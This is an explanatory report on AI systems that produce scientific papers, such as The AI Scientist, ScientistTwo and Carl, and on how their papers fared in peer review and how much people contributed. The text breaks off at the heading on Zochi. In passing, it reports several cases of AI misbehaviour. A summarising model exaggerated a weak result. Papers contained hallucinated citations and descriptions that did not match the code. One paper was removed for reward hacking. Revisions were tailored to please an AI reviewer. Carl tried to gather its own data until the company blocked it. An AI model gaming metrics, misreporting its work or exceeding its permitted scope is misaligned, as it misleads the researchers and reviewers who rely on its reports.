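# Can an AI system produce a peer-reviewed scientific paper end to end?

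## What counts as a peer-reviewed paper produced end to end by AI?

In peer review, experts who had no part in the research read a paper and recommend that a conference or journal accept or reject it. Since 2025, several groups have claimed that papers written by their AI systems passed this review. The best-known case is The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners. In 2025 it produced a manuscript that scored above the acceptance threshold of a machine-learning workshop. The significance of such a claim depends on what kind of review the paper went through and what people contributed to the process.

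Every system in this field is built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text to generate text and code. On its own, an LLM only returns text in answer to a prompt. An agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools. Software passes the model's output to a search engine or a code interpreter, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats. If a program crashes, for example, the model receives the error message and writes a corrected version. This loop lets an LLM carry out an experiment as well as describe one.

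People tried to automate scientific research long before LLMs. DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in the 1960s, inferred the structure of organic molecules from mass-spectrometry data, automating one step of a chemist's analysis. Douglas Lenat's AM, from the 1970s, built new mathematical concepts from elementary ones and proposed conjectures, but could not prove them. The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, automated more of the research process. It formed hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes, chose experiments to test them and ran those experiments with laboratory robots. People still wrote the papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist as the first system to cover the whole process, including writing.

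### The stages of a research project

A machine-learning project usually begins with a question, such as whether a particular change to the training procedure makes a network more reliable on unfamiliar data. The researcher searches the literature to see whether someone has already answered it. The experiment is normally a program that trains one network with the change and another without it, ideally several times, because chance affects each run. The researcher then turns the logged numbers into comparisons, plots and a conclusion, writes the manuscript, submits it to a venue, and replies to the reviewers. Nearly all of this happens on a computer, which makes machine learning an obvious field to automate first. Yamada and colleagues restrict their system to computational experiments; a similar system for chemistry would need an automated laboratory, or people to do the bench work.

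Conferences treat AI help with some of these stages more strictly than help with others. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, requires authors to disclose AI help with proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosing help with drafting parts of the paper, finding relevant literature or improving the prose. The organisers evidently care more about where the scientific content came from than about who wrote the text.

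### How peer review works in machine learning

Conference papers carry more weight relative to journal articles in computer science than in most fields. ICLR is one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, along with NeurIPS and ICML, and it is the easiest to study because it publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

Review at ICLR is double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors do not see each other's names. The organisers first reject some submissions without review, often for breaching anonymity or the page limit. This is called desk rejection. For the 2026 conference, ICLR also desk-rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references, which are citations to works that do not exist or that nobody can find.

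Three to five reviewers then read each remaining paper. ICLR asks them what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and whether the work adds knowledge of value to the community. A paper does not have to beat the best existing method. Reviewers do not have to read the appendix, and in its 2027 author guidelines ICLR encourages them to look at supplementary code but does not require it. Each reviewer writes a report, scores the paper separately for soundness, presentation and contribution, scores their own confidence, and gives an overall rating. In 2024 and 2025 the overall rating could be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10.

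The next stage is the rebuttal, in which authors answer the reviews, often run additional experiments, and may upload a revised paper. Reviewers can then change their ratings. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, compared ratings before and after this stage. At ICLR 2025, 75% of individual ratings stayed the same, 23% rose and about 1% fell. Papers whose average rating rose were accepted 56% of the time, against 8% for papers whose average did not change. The rebuttal doesn't explain all of that difference, because the papers that rose had also started higher (an average of 5.21 against 4.30). Still, ICLR accepts roughly the top 30% of papers, and nearly a fifth of the papers rated in the top 30% before the rebuttal had fallen out of it afterwards. The reply to reviewers can therefore decide whether a borderline paper is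 accepted, and if a system stops at the finished manuscript, someone else has to write that reply.

The last step is the meta-review, in which an organiser or area chair weighs the individual reviews and makes the final judgement. High review scores make acceptance likely but do not guarantee it. Under ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines*, the chair summarises the paper and the discussion, considers how the authors responded to each objection, and justifies a recommendation to accept or reject. For borderline papers, the chair must also meet with the reviewers and may give less weight to a reviewer who refuses to attend.

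### Workshop, main track and journal

These steps belong to the main track, the competitive, archival part of a conference. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with a lower standard for acceptance. Researchers use workshops to show preliminary work, and many main-track papers began as workshop papers. ICLR does not count a workshop paper as previously published if the workshop has no published proceedings, so researchers can later submit the same work to the main track.

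"I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), the workshop that reviewed The AI Scientist's manuscripts, met at ICLR 2025 and invited negative results from applied deep learning. Full papers could be at most four pages long. According to ICBINB's *Reviewer guidelines*, reviewers judged rigour, novelty, clarity and fit with the theme. The organisers listed no rebuttal stage between the reviews and the reviewers' final recommendations. The workshop took about four weeks from the submission deadline to the notification of authors, compared with nearly four months for the conference's main track.

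ICLR (2025) reports that its main track accepted 3,704 of 11,603 submissions that year, or 32%, while Yamada and colleagues put the rate for the ICBINB workshop at 70%. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student would also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%.

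The two percentages probably understate the gap in standards, because an acceptance rate depends on the quality of submissions as well as the strictness of reviewers, and authors tend to send workshops their less finished work. The rate also depends on whether withdrawn papers are counted. For 2026, ICLR reports a rate of 27.4%, or 5,355 acceptances out of 19,525 valid submissions, including thousands that were withdrawn. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 39% were accepted. For an AI system that submits everything and withdraws nothing, the right comparison is closer to the higher figure.

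Journals and conferences differ as much in their criteria as in their strictness. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) reviews papers all year round. Its editors allow two to four weeks of discussion, with as many revisions as authors and reviewers need, and aim to decide about nine weeks after submission. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, a paper must support its claims with accurate and convincing evidence, interest some of the journal's readers, and communicate its findings to them clearly. The editors deliberately don't require novelty or significance, so a careful but modest paper might do better at TMLR than at ICLR. However, they say that a paper generated fully by AI is unlikely to meet the requirement of interest and clarity, at least with current systems. They also say in TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* that they expect the ideas, claims and results in submissions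 to come from humans.

### What people may still do

A system works end to end if it carries out every stage, from choosing the question to finishing the manuscript, and no human changes the content. Other kinds of human help are allowed.

| Human help | What the person does | Is the paper still end to end? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the topic | Names a field or theme within which the system finds its own question | Yes |
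| Selecting outputs | Decides which ideas, experiments or drafts go forward, without editing them | Yes |
| Checking code | Reads or reruns the program behind the results | Yes, if the person only keeps or discards the work; no, if the person repairs it |
| Editing text or figures | Rewrites passages, redraws plots, corrects citations | No |
| Writing the rebuttal | Answers the reviewers and perhaps revises the paper | Yes for the manuscript as submitted; no for a version that the person revised |

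Developers draw the line in much the same place. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that people gave the system a broad topic and picked three papers to submit, but changed nothing in them. Yamada and colleagues say that Autoscience's system, Carl, was less automated because people wrote the related-work section of its papers and edited other sections by hand. With Intology's system, Zochi, people verified results before submission and dealt with the reviewers, according to Scientific American. All three developers can truthfully say that an AI system produced a paper, but they would mean rather different things.

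Even permitted help can include a good deal of scientific work. Setting a topic may mean typing one line, or choosing the data and steering the system towards questions that suit the venue. Yamada and colleagues picked real-world datasets for one of their manuscripts and rewrote the prompt to emphasise fields such as agriculture and public health. The system still chose the question, but from a smaller range.

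Human selection is the most contentious item. Yamada and colleagues argue that their filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same papers along with many worse ones. This is correct as a point about authorship, since choosing a paper doesn't make someone its author, but selection still matters when an acceptance serves as evidence of ability. Suppose that each draft from a system independently has a one in twenty chance of being good enough for a workshop. The chance that twenty drafts include at least one good one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A person who can recognise the good draft will therefore have a submission worth accepting about 64% of the time, compared with 5% for a draft chosen at random. Most of that success rate comes from the person's selection, even though they wrote nothing. Recognising which results are sound and worth publishing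 is also part of a scientist's job, so a system that relies on people for it lacks one of the skills that the paper is supposed to demonstrate.

Under current rules, ICLR, the ICBINB workshop and TMLR all bar LLMs as authors, so a human has to sign the paper and take responsibility for its errors. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference also does not allow purely AI-written papers. If that rule holds, a lack of openly AI-written papers in ICLR's main track would be weak evidence that a system could not write one that reviewers would accept.

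### A ladder of milestones

"An AI system wrote a peer-reviewed paper" can refer to several achievements of very different difficulty. In rough order they are:

1. A complete manuscript. The system turns a topic into a finished paper, but no outsider has judged it.
2. Workshop acceptance. Independent reviewers find a short paper good enough for a venue that takes most of what it receives.
3. Main-track acceptance. The paper competes with finished work for a place that about a third of submissions obtain, and it survives a rebuttal and a meta-review.
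4. Journal publication. Reviewers and an editor are satisfied that the evidence supports the claims, if necessary after several revisions.
5. Repeated acceptance without selection. Everything that the system produces, or a random sample of it, goes to reviewers, and a known share passes.
6. A result that other researchers use. People with no stake in the system build on the finding or rely on it in their own work.

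Even the less demanding standards have borderline cases. Sakana AI counts a paper as having passed peer review if its average score exceeds the workshop's average acceptance threshold, but its team withdrew the manuscript before the organisers wrote any meta-review. The score is strong evidence that the workshop would have accepted the paper, but it is not a formal acceptance.

The order of these milestones is not strict either. A sound replication study could meet TMLR's criteria but be rejected by ICLR for not contributing new knowledge. Repeated workshop acceptances, with no one selecting the best drafts first, would arguably reveal more about a system than one main-track paper chosen from hundreds of drafts, because they would give a success rate. The last milestone does not depend on peer review, because other researchers can check a proof, run a faster algorithm or test a predicted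 molecule even if no one has reviewed a manuscript about it.

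## How does an AI system turn a topic into a finished paper?

The AI Scientist is the easiest system to study in detail because its developers published the code, prompts and settings. It proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes a manuscript and then reviews it. It does this using general-purpose LLMs from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Yamada and colleagues built the surrounding program, which assembles each prompt, runs the code that the models write, and moves the project to its next phase.

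The program comes in two versions. The template-based version starts from a small working experiment that a person wrote. The template-free version writes its own code from scratch and produced the manuscripts submitted to the ICBINB workshop.

### Finding an idea

In both versions, a person names an area of machine learning and an LLM proposes ideas within it. The program saves each idea and includes the earlier ones in the next prompt, with an instruction to propose something different. In the template-based version, an idea consists of a title, an experiment plan, and the model's own ratings, from 1 to 10, of how interesting, feasible and novel the idea is. The prompt includes instructions to act as an ambitious PhD student but to rate ideas cautiously. The model then has up to three rounds to improve the idea.

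Next, the system checks the idea against the literature. The model writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and receives the abstracts of the top ten results. It can search for up to ten rounds before deciding whether the idea is novel, and the program discards ideas that are too close to existing papers. The model has instructions to judge harshly, but it will miss earlier work if it doesn't try the right search terms, for example when researchers in another field have published the same idea under a different name.

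In the template-free version, the model first writes a proposal that resembles a paper's abstract, and it must search the literature at least once before finalising the text. One proposal for the ICBINB workshop concerned compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who understands "walk" and "jump twice" also understands "walk twice". The hypothesis was that an extra penalty during training would help neural networks do this. The proposal included tests on two synthetic benchmarks, as well as on machine translation and semantic parsing, and listed the risk that a badly balanced penalty could reduce accuracy on the main task. It became the manuscript that scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the result it reported was negative.

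### Experiments from a template

A template is a short program that already trains a model and measures the result. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. Another trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to reproduce simple patterns of points. The LLM plans up to five experiments and carries them out in order. It changes the template for each one using Aider, an open-source coding assistant. If a program crashes, Aider has up to four more attempts to fix it. Each experiment can run for at most two hours. After each experiment, the LLM writes notes on the outcome in a journal, which it uses to plan the next experiment and later to write the paper.

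Starting from a template makes the work more reliable because the system begins with a working program and a baseline result. It also restricts what the system can study, since every idea has to be a variation on a program that a person chose, and the prompt specifies that the model will have no other datasets. The fixed order is another weakness because a poor decision in an early experiment affects all the later ones.

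### Experiments as a tree search

The template-free version replaces the single sequence of experiments with a tree in which each node is one attempt at an experiment. A node holds a short plan, the program, any error message, the running time, the measured results, the figures, and comments from other models on the code and figures. When one node branches from another, its program is a revision of the earlier one.

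To create a node, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and a complete program, which the system runs immediately. If the program crashes, the system stores the error message and marks the node as buggy. Otherwise, the system plots the results and passes the plots to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. If GPT-4o finds a flaw such as a missing legend or a misleading axis, the system also marks the node as buggy.

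A "non-buggy" program can therefore run without errors and produce tidy plots but still test something other than the hypothesis. OpenAI's o3 also comments on the code, which should catch some of these cases, but Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures.

The tree grows by several nodes at a time. With a probability set by the developers, the system picks a buggy node and creates a child node that tries to repair it. Otherwise it picks a non-buggy node and creates a child that tries to improve on it. GPT-4o chooses among the non-buggy nodes based on their results, how training progressed and the quality of the plots. For the workshop manuscripts, the developers set the probability of debugging to 1, so repairs took priority over improvements, and limited the debugging depth to three. In later comparisons of LLMs, they lowered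 the probability to 0.2. The tree suits code written by LLMs because many attempts fail, and the system can give up on one branch without losing progress on the others.

The search has four stages, each with its own tree:

1. **Preliminary investigation.** The system writes a simple version of the experiment, and the stage ends when a program runs without errors. The workshop runs allowed 21 nodes for this.
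2. **Hyperparameter tuning.** The system varies settings such as the learning rate, with a budget of 12 nodes. According to the main article, the stage ends when training is stable and the program works on at least two datasets. The supplement instead requires the program to beat the baseline, on measures that an LLM chose just after the idea.
3. **Research agenda.** The system carries out the main experiments until it has used up its budget, again 12 nodes.
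4. **Ablation studies.** An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. This stage also ends when its 12 nodes run out.

At the end of each stage, an LLM compares the nodes at the tips of the branches and selects the most promising one as the root of the next stage's tree. The system can also rerun an experiment with different random seeds and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the results. Because the system handles this repetition separately, its prompt for finding weaknesses in an experiment instructs the model never to criticise a lack of statistical rigour.

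Yamada and colleagues show a tree from an actual run. The topic was shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that happens to predict the right answer in its training data but fails elsewhere. The system proposed suppressing features that the network learns unusually fast, on the theory that shortcuts are easy to learn. In the root node, it built a version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with colour added as a misleading clue to the digit. In other nodes, it tuned the strength of the suppression, fixed a crash during training, and rebalanced the data so that every combination of digit and colour had examples. It also added two harder datasets, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and Waterbirds (pictures of birds combined with backgrounds of land or water). The ablations varied the length of the warm-up period and how the program applied the penalty. Much of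 this is ordinary research engineering.

The supplement follows another idea on the same subject and includes results. Here the system added a penalty to the network's usual training loss ℓ, so that training minimised

ℓ + λ(∂ℓ/∂α)²

where α controls how far an image's colours fade towards grey and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a change in colour would alter the loss a great deal, the penalty is large, so the network has a reason to ignore colour. The system measured success by worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of digit and colour that the network handled worst.

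In the first stage, the reported worst-group accuracies of three nodes were about 70%, 95% and 96% for the same basic idea, so the details of the implementation mattered a great deal. After tuning, the best node reached 95.4% on coloured digits, compared with 94.4% for ordinary training. On coloured pictures of clothing it did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 31.1% against 31.5%. A researcher might well have dropped the idea after seeing these results, but the system went on to the third stage, where it revised the penalty and added a dataset of tinted photographs, and then to ten ablations. None of the four stages includes a decision about whether to drop an idea, and in the workshop experiment people made that decision when they chose which attempts to keep.

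### Writing the manuscript

In the template-free version, the model that writes the paper works from summaries of the baseline, the main experiments and the ablations rather than from the full record of the search. An LLM condenses the journal into these summaries and can exaggerate results in the process. In the example above, the summary of the first stage described the 70% result as a significant improvement, even though two other nodes had reached about 95%.

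The system then writes one script that turns the saved data into final figures, and a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 writes the whole manuscript in LaTeX, the typesetting language most machine-learning researchers use. The template-based version instead fills in a blank conference template one section at a time. To find references, the program searches Semantic Scholar in 20 rounds and compares the results with the draft. The model writes a short justification for each paper it might cite, and later uses it to place the citation in the text.

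The model then revises the draft over several rounds, using a list of LaTeX errors, unused figures and duplicate figures, along with a vision model's comments on whether each caption matches its image. For the workshop submissions, people also included the page limit in the writing prompt and explained that the organisers wanted pitfalls and negative or inconclusive results, which was useful advice for a system whose experiment had failed.

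Finally, the automated reviewer writes five reviews and a meta-review. In this design the review comes last and does not lead to new experiments.

### What more computation buys

The tree search can use any number of nodes, so Yamada and colleagues tested whether a longer search leads to a better paper. They gave the last two stages a combined budget of 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes, split equally. For each budget, they took the best third-stage node within the limit and reran the ablations from it. This produced six papers per budget, two for each of three ideas, and the automated reviewer scored every paper five times.

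Average scores rose with the number of nodes, but only slightly. The developers' plot of the averages runs from 3.2 to 4.0 on a ten-point rating, so using eight times as many nodes raised the average by less than one point. The 30 scores behind each average come from six papers on the same three ideas, which makes them weaker evidence than 30 independent scores would be. Part of the gain is also to be expected, because the best of 16 attempts will usually be better than the best of two.

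Newer LLMs also produced higher-scoring papers. Among models released between 2023 and 2025, release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Sakana AI calls this a scaling law and therefore expects future versions to be substantially more capable. The trend is statistically clear, but it is based on about a dozen models, with three to six papers for each. All the scores came from the automated reviewer, which the developers had checked against past conference decisions.

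The template-based version costs about $10 to $15 per paper, according to the supplement. The template-free version usually takes from several hours to 15 hours, the limit the team set. A full search for a workshop manuscript could involve 57 nodes of up to an hour each, so it could finish within that limit only by running nodes in parallel. These figures are for a single run. A paper worth submitting costs more, because people discarded many ideas, experiments and drafts for each manuscript they sent to the workshop.

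### Dividing the work among agents

The AI Scientist uses different models for different tasks, but one central program directs them all. Other developers have built their systems as teams of agents. FARS, one of whose papers went to the journal *IEEE Access*, divides the work among four specialised agents. An agent with a single job needs fewer instructions and processes less irrelevant text, which generally makes an LLM more reliable. But each agent depends on what it receives from the others. If one agent records a result wrongly, an agent that only writes the paper is unlikely to notice.

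*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google Cloud AI Research that divides the work much further, among more than twenty named agents. Most of these agents are the same two models in different roles. Claude Opus 4.8 does most of the coding and Gemini 3.6 Flash does nearly everything else. In most stages, one agent produces something, a critic accepts it, rejects it or returns it with comments, and another agent revises it for a limited number of rounds.

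ScientistTwo starts from a published paper and its code. One agent lists the weaknesses of the paper's method, and a second checks whether the list is good enough to guide an improvement. One of these starting papers presented a method for detecting inputs unlike anything in a network's training data. The method combined features from several layers and gave more weight to layers whose features varied more. The first agent objected that features can vary for reasons unrelated to the classes, such as noise or a changing background, and suggested weighting layers by how well they separate the classes.

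Other agents turn the weaknesses into ideas and rank them by novelty. ScientistTwo then reproduces the published result on part of the benchmark and tests the most novel ideas on the same part. It drops an idea that does much worse than the published method, adjusts a promising one for up to two rounds, and moves a clear success to the full benchmark. After each round, an agent studies the successes and failures and proposes new ideas. The search stops after four successful ideas or a fixed number of rounds. If no idea has worked by then, the system abandons the problem, which The AI Scientist has no procedure for doing.

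The ablations also matter more than in The AI Scientist, because they can overturn a result. One of ScientistTwo's methods for classifying medical time series beat the published method on five of six measures. The ablations showed that most of the gain came from two standard training techniques and very little from the new component, so the critic did not count it as a contribution. AutoSOTA, a system that adjusts published code to raise a single score, had used one of those techniques and a larger network on the same problem, and reported the higher accuracy as a success.

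Once a draft exists, ScientistTwo simulates peer review. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer scores the draft, and if the score is below 8 out of 10, other agents run more experiments to answer the criticisms and then revise the text. This can happen up to twice. A meta-review agent may then send the project back for one more attempt to improve the method. Unlike The AI Scientist, which stops when the manuscript is finished, ScientistTwo does much of the work that human authors do during a rebuttal, though only in response to an AI reviewer.

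### Beating published results

Nam and colleagues tested ScientistTwo on 107 papers: 38 from NeurIPS 2025, 5 from ICLR 2026 and 64 that ICML 2026 had selected as spotlights, a distinction for its stronger papers. They report that the system beat the published method on 86 of them (80%), with an average relative gain of 25.2%.

The average overstates the typical gain. It leaves out the 21 failures, and the median gain among the successes was 7.7%, so a few very large improvements must account for much of the total. The average was 13.9% on the NeurIPS problems and 3.8% on the ICLR problems, which implies roughly 35% on the ICML problems. Relative gains on different measures are also hard to compare. Cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is a 50% gain, while raising accuracy from 90% to 91% is a gain of about 1%, yet both changes remove one mistake per hundred cases.

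A more typical improvement comes from one of ScientistTwo's own showcase results, a time-series forecasting method that retrieves similar stretches of past data, separates slow trends from short fluctuations, and learns how much weight to give each. Its average squared error across seven datasets was 0.1892, about 2.5% lower than the published method's 0.1940. Its average absolute error was less than 0.2% lower, and it did slightly worse on electricity data. Many accepted papers report gains of this size.

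Some of ScientistTwo's improvement could also come from fitting the benchmark, because it tests several ideas on the full benchmark, adjusts them and keeps the best. Human researchers often do the same, so the published results may be inflated too. A fair test would compare the two methods on data that neither had used.

In one experiment, the developers gave ScientistTwo its own result as the next starting point. On a problem about splitting text into tokens, it improved on the published method by 10.9%, then on its own method by 9.6%, and then by a further 8.2%. This suggests that the system can build on its own work, at least when it keeps the same measure of success.

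All 107 tasks are easier than research from scratch because the published paper supplies the question, the data, the measure of success and a working program. The paper's acceptance also shows that reviewers found the question worth asking. The developers kept only papers that met certain conditions, such as having results that they could reproduce. Choosing a good question requires knowing what others have missed and which results would matter, and ScientistTwo skips that stage. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a person defines the challenge and the system looks for a way to advance it. They still call the process end to end, but it does not meet the definition in the previous section because a person has chosen the question. The AI Scientist covered more of the process, though its work was weaker.

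### Scores from AI reviewers

The developers also asked whether the resulting papers were good enough for a leading conference. ScholarPeer would have accepted 92% of them, but this says little, because ScientistTwo revises its drafts to satisfy ScholarPeer. The more informative scores come from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that the system did not use during development. The developers gave it both the original human papers and ScientistTwo's papers on the same groups of problems:

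| Source of the problems | Human papers: average score | Human papers: accepted | ScientistTwo: average score | ScientistTwo: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5.5 | 29 of 38 | 5.6 | 25 of 33 |
| ICLR 2026 | 5.2 | 3 of 5 | 5.4 | 3 of 4 |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.1 | 62 of 64 | 5.7 | 34 of 49 |

Nam and colleagues conclude that ScientistTwo's papers score higher than the average accepted paper at NeurIPS and ICLR. The margins are only 0.1 and 0.2 points, and the ICLR comparison includes only a handful of papers. On the ICML problems, which make up most of the sample, the human papers scored clearly higher, as the developers acknowledge. The comparison also leaves out the problems on which ScientistTwo produced no successful paper. If those count as failures, the reviewer would have accepted 62 papers from 107 attempts (58%), compared with 94 of the 107 human originals (88%).

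Still, this is a large advance on earlier systems. The same reviewer gave three papers by the template-free AI Scientist an average score of 2.5 and accepted none. Newer LLMs presumably explain some of the difference, but the comparison does not separate their effect from that of ScientistTwo's design.

The simulated peer review helped at first. On the ICML problems, the Stanford reviewer accepted 49% of the papers before any simulated review and 73% after one round. After a second round, its acceptance rate fell to 69%, while ScholarPeer's rose from 80% to 94%. The first round evidently improved the papers by both reviewers' criteria, while the second seems mainly to have tailored them to ScholarPeer's.

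Nine human reviewers also read 33 of the papers, all on problems from NeurIPS. They compared each one with a human-written paper on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant the two were equally good. The papers averaged 3.0 overall, 3.5 for the choice of baselines and benchmarks, and 2.9 for the soundness of the method. This is better evidence than the scores from AI reviewers, but the developers organised the exercise themselves. When the developers describe one of the system's papers as accepted under ICLR's procedures, they mean that AI reviewers accepted it.

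### Checking the papers against the code

An impressive manuscript can still misreport what the program did. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier system from the same Google group, lists failures that reviewers may miss if they assess only the text: fabricated citations, scores that nobody can reproduce, and descriptions that do not match the code. The group developed an automated audit to detect these problems, and *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presents it as a way to evaluate AI-generated papers in general.

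Nam and colleagues applied the audit to 49 of ScientistTwo's 86 papers. It reruns the code to check whether it reproduces the reported scores, and checks for broken task rules, including reward hacking (raising a score by exploiting the way it is measured). It also checks whether each reference exists and whether the paper describes the code accurately. All 49 papers passed, and none of their 1,814 references was hallucinated.

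These are the results after correction. Before an agent checked the references against live search results, 19 of them, or about 1%, were hallucinated. In 11 of the 49 papers, the description of the method did not match the code until an agent rewrote the text. The developers also removed a fiftieth paper because its code contained reward hacking. The results therefore show that agents can find and repair such errors, not that the system avoids making them.

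The audit also has limits. A reference can exist and still not support the sentence that cites it. Rewriting a description to fit the code makes the paper accurate about what the program did, but the program may still be a poor test of the idea. And LLMs do much of the checking as well as the research, so the audit could miss errors that the models tend to make in both roles.

ScientistTwo took two to three days and about $3,765 for each of the 33 NeurIPS problems it solved, at least 250 times the cost of a template-based paper from The AI Scientist. At that rate, one attempt at all 107 problems would cost about $400,000. Most of the time and money goes to running experiments and revising ideas based on the results.

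Independent researchers have not been able to repeat the tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most of the evidence comes from ScientistTwo's developers, and it found no public release of the system.

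## Which AI-written papers have passed peer review, and what did humans do?

ScientistTwo's papers have been reviewed only by AI reviewers and a small human panel that its developers organised. Papers from a few other systems have gone through review at venues that the systems' developers did not run. The AI Scientist, Autoscience's Carl and Intology's Zochi each had some success in 2025. Most public information about these three systems comes from the companies that built them, and each company claims to have been first at something. In October 2025, a group based mainly at Stanford held a conference that required every paper to have an AI system as its first author.

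### The AI Scientist at ICLR 2025

Before submitting any manuscripts for Sakana AI's test, Yamada and colleagues obtained consent from ICLR's leadership, the organisers of the ICBINB workshop and the University of British Columbia's ethics board. They submitted only to the workshop, and agreed with its organisers on three manuscripts to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in all.

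Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones. This is a reasonable design, because general suspicion would affect human and AI papers alike. But a reviewer who recognised an LLM's style could still have marked a paper down for it, or been lenient out of curiosity.

The system generated ideas from a prompt describing the workshop's theme, and the team chose the three manuscripts by keeping the most promising outputs at each stage. The team required that the idea fit the workshop, that the code implement the idea correctly and run without errors, and that the formatting be right. Checking the topic and formatting is routine, but checking the code takes scientific judgement, because someone has to understand the hypothesis and decide whether the program tests it. Incorrect implementations are a common failure of the system, so this check could have removed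 many unsound papers before any reviewer saw them.

Sakana AI gives a looser account of the final choice, saying that its team looked at the finished papers and submitted the three it thought best, considering variety as well as quality. The team had also encouraged the system to repeat the papers' experiments several times to make the results more reliable. Nobody rewrote the text or the code, so the manuscripts still count as end to end, although people had judged the science before submission.

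One manuscript, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", reported that an extra training penalty failed to help networks combine familiar parts. Its three reviewers gave it scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means a weak accept and 7 an accept. The average of 6.33 placed it around 19th out of 43 submissions, in the top 45%, and comfortably within the roughly 30 (about 70%) that the workshop accepted. The scores were close, so the result did not depend on one generous reviewer. The other two manuscripts did not meet the bar for acceptance.

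Even so, the workshop never formally accepted the paper. The team had decided before the review to withdraw all three manuscripts whatever their scores. It did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on how to disclose and evaluate it. The team and ICLR had also agreed to keep the manuscripts off the conference's public review forum.

The organisers knew about the withdrawal, so they did not write a meta-review. Sakana AI acknowledges that a meta-review could in theory have led to rejection. Yamada and colleagues, who developed the system, report that the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper. The paper's rank makes this account credible.

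Later accounts tend to omit that the workshop made no final decision. Yamada and colleagues say in their abstract that the manuscript passed the first round of peer review, but in a figure caption they call it accepted. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes the manuscript as the first fully AI-authored paper to clear "formal academic scrutiny". The institute, where one of the system's developers is a faculty member, also says that *Nature* published the research in March 2026. Human researchers wrote the *Nature* article, which is about The AI Scientist, so it is not an example of a journal accepting an AI-written paper.

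### Carl's workshop papers

Carl, an AI system from the startup Autoscience Institute, had papers under review at ICLR 2025 workshops at about the same time as The AI Scientist. The workshops accepted three of Carl's four submissions, according to *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* (Buntz, 2025). The review was double-blind, and *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (Undark, 2026) adds that the reviewers did not know that Carl was an AI system. They therefore had less reason to be suspicious than the reviewers at ICBINB.

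The amount of human help varied from paper to paper. Sakana AI, quoting Autoscience's technical report, says that people wrote the related-work section, polished the language, and edited the citations and formatting by hand. Polishing the language changes little of the science, but writing the related-work section is a larger contribution because that section tells reviewers what earlier researchers found and what the new paper adds. LLMs are also prone to errors in that section, as The AI Scientist's inaccurate citations show. Autoscience's papers do not meet the definition of end to end, although Cowan uses the phrase for them.

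Sakana AI also objects to the venue. Carl's papers went to the Tiny Papers track, which aims to be inclusive and requires less of authors than most ICLR workshops. Sakana AI says that the reviewers on average recommended rejection and the track accepted the papers anyway, and it cites the reviews that Autoscience published for two of them.

Buntz reports that Autoscience replied that Carl had the better success rate, at three out of four against one out of three for The AI Scientist, and that Carl's papers went through a meta-review. Autoscience also said that Carl's papers went to standard ICLR workshops, while Sakana AI chose a niche venue for negative results. The success rates are of little use for comparing the systems, because they cover only seven papers at different venues. The point about meta-review is fair, because Carl's papers have a formal decision that The AI Scientist's manuscript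 lacks. However, if Sakana AI's account of the scores is right, reviewers rated The AI Scientist's manuscript considerably higher than Carl's papers.

The complaint about negative results also has some merit. A workshop that invites failed experiments suits a system whose experiments often fail, since a failed hypothesis does not count against the paper. Sakana AI answers that it picked ICBINB for its broad scope and that science needs places to publish negative findings, and the complaint and this answer can both be true. Reviewers still had to find the failure informative, but the system did not have to discover anything that worked.

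In April 2025 Autoscience reported a stronger result. An ICLR 2025 workshop had accepted "Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations", a full-length paper that an improved version of Carl had developed from an idea in the earlier submissions. Carl's probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, used the activity at the start of a text to predict whether a language model would refuse a request, and it was right 93.1% of the time. Autoscience says that people made only minor edits to citations and formatting. This is close to end to end and answers part of Sakana AI's objection, but Buntz does not give the paper's review scores or say how many other manuscripts the company considered.

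That last number could be large. Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience sometimes produces "more papers than we can even read ourselves". He also said that people are better than LLMs at long-term planning, and that Carl often tried to collect its own data but the company had blocked it from doing so. People therefore contributed by choosing which papers to submit and limiting what the system could study, even when they barely edited the text.

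### Zochi at ACL 2025

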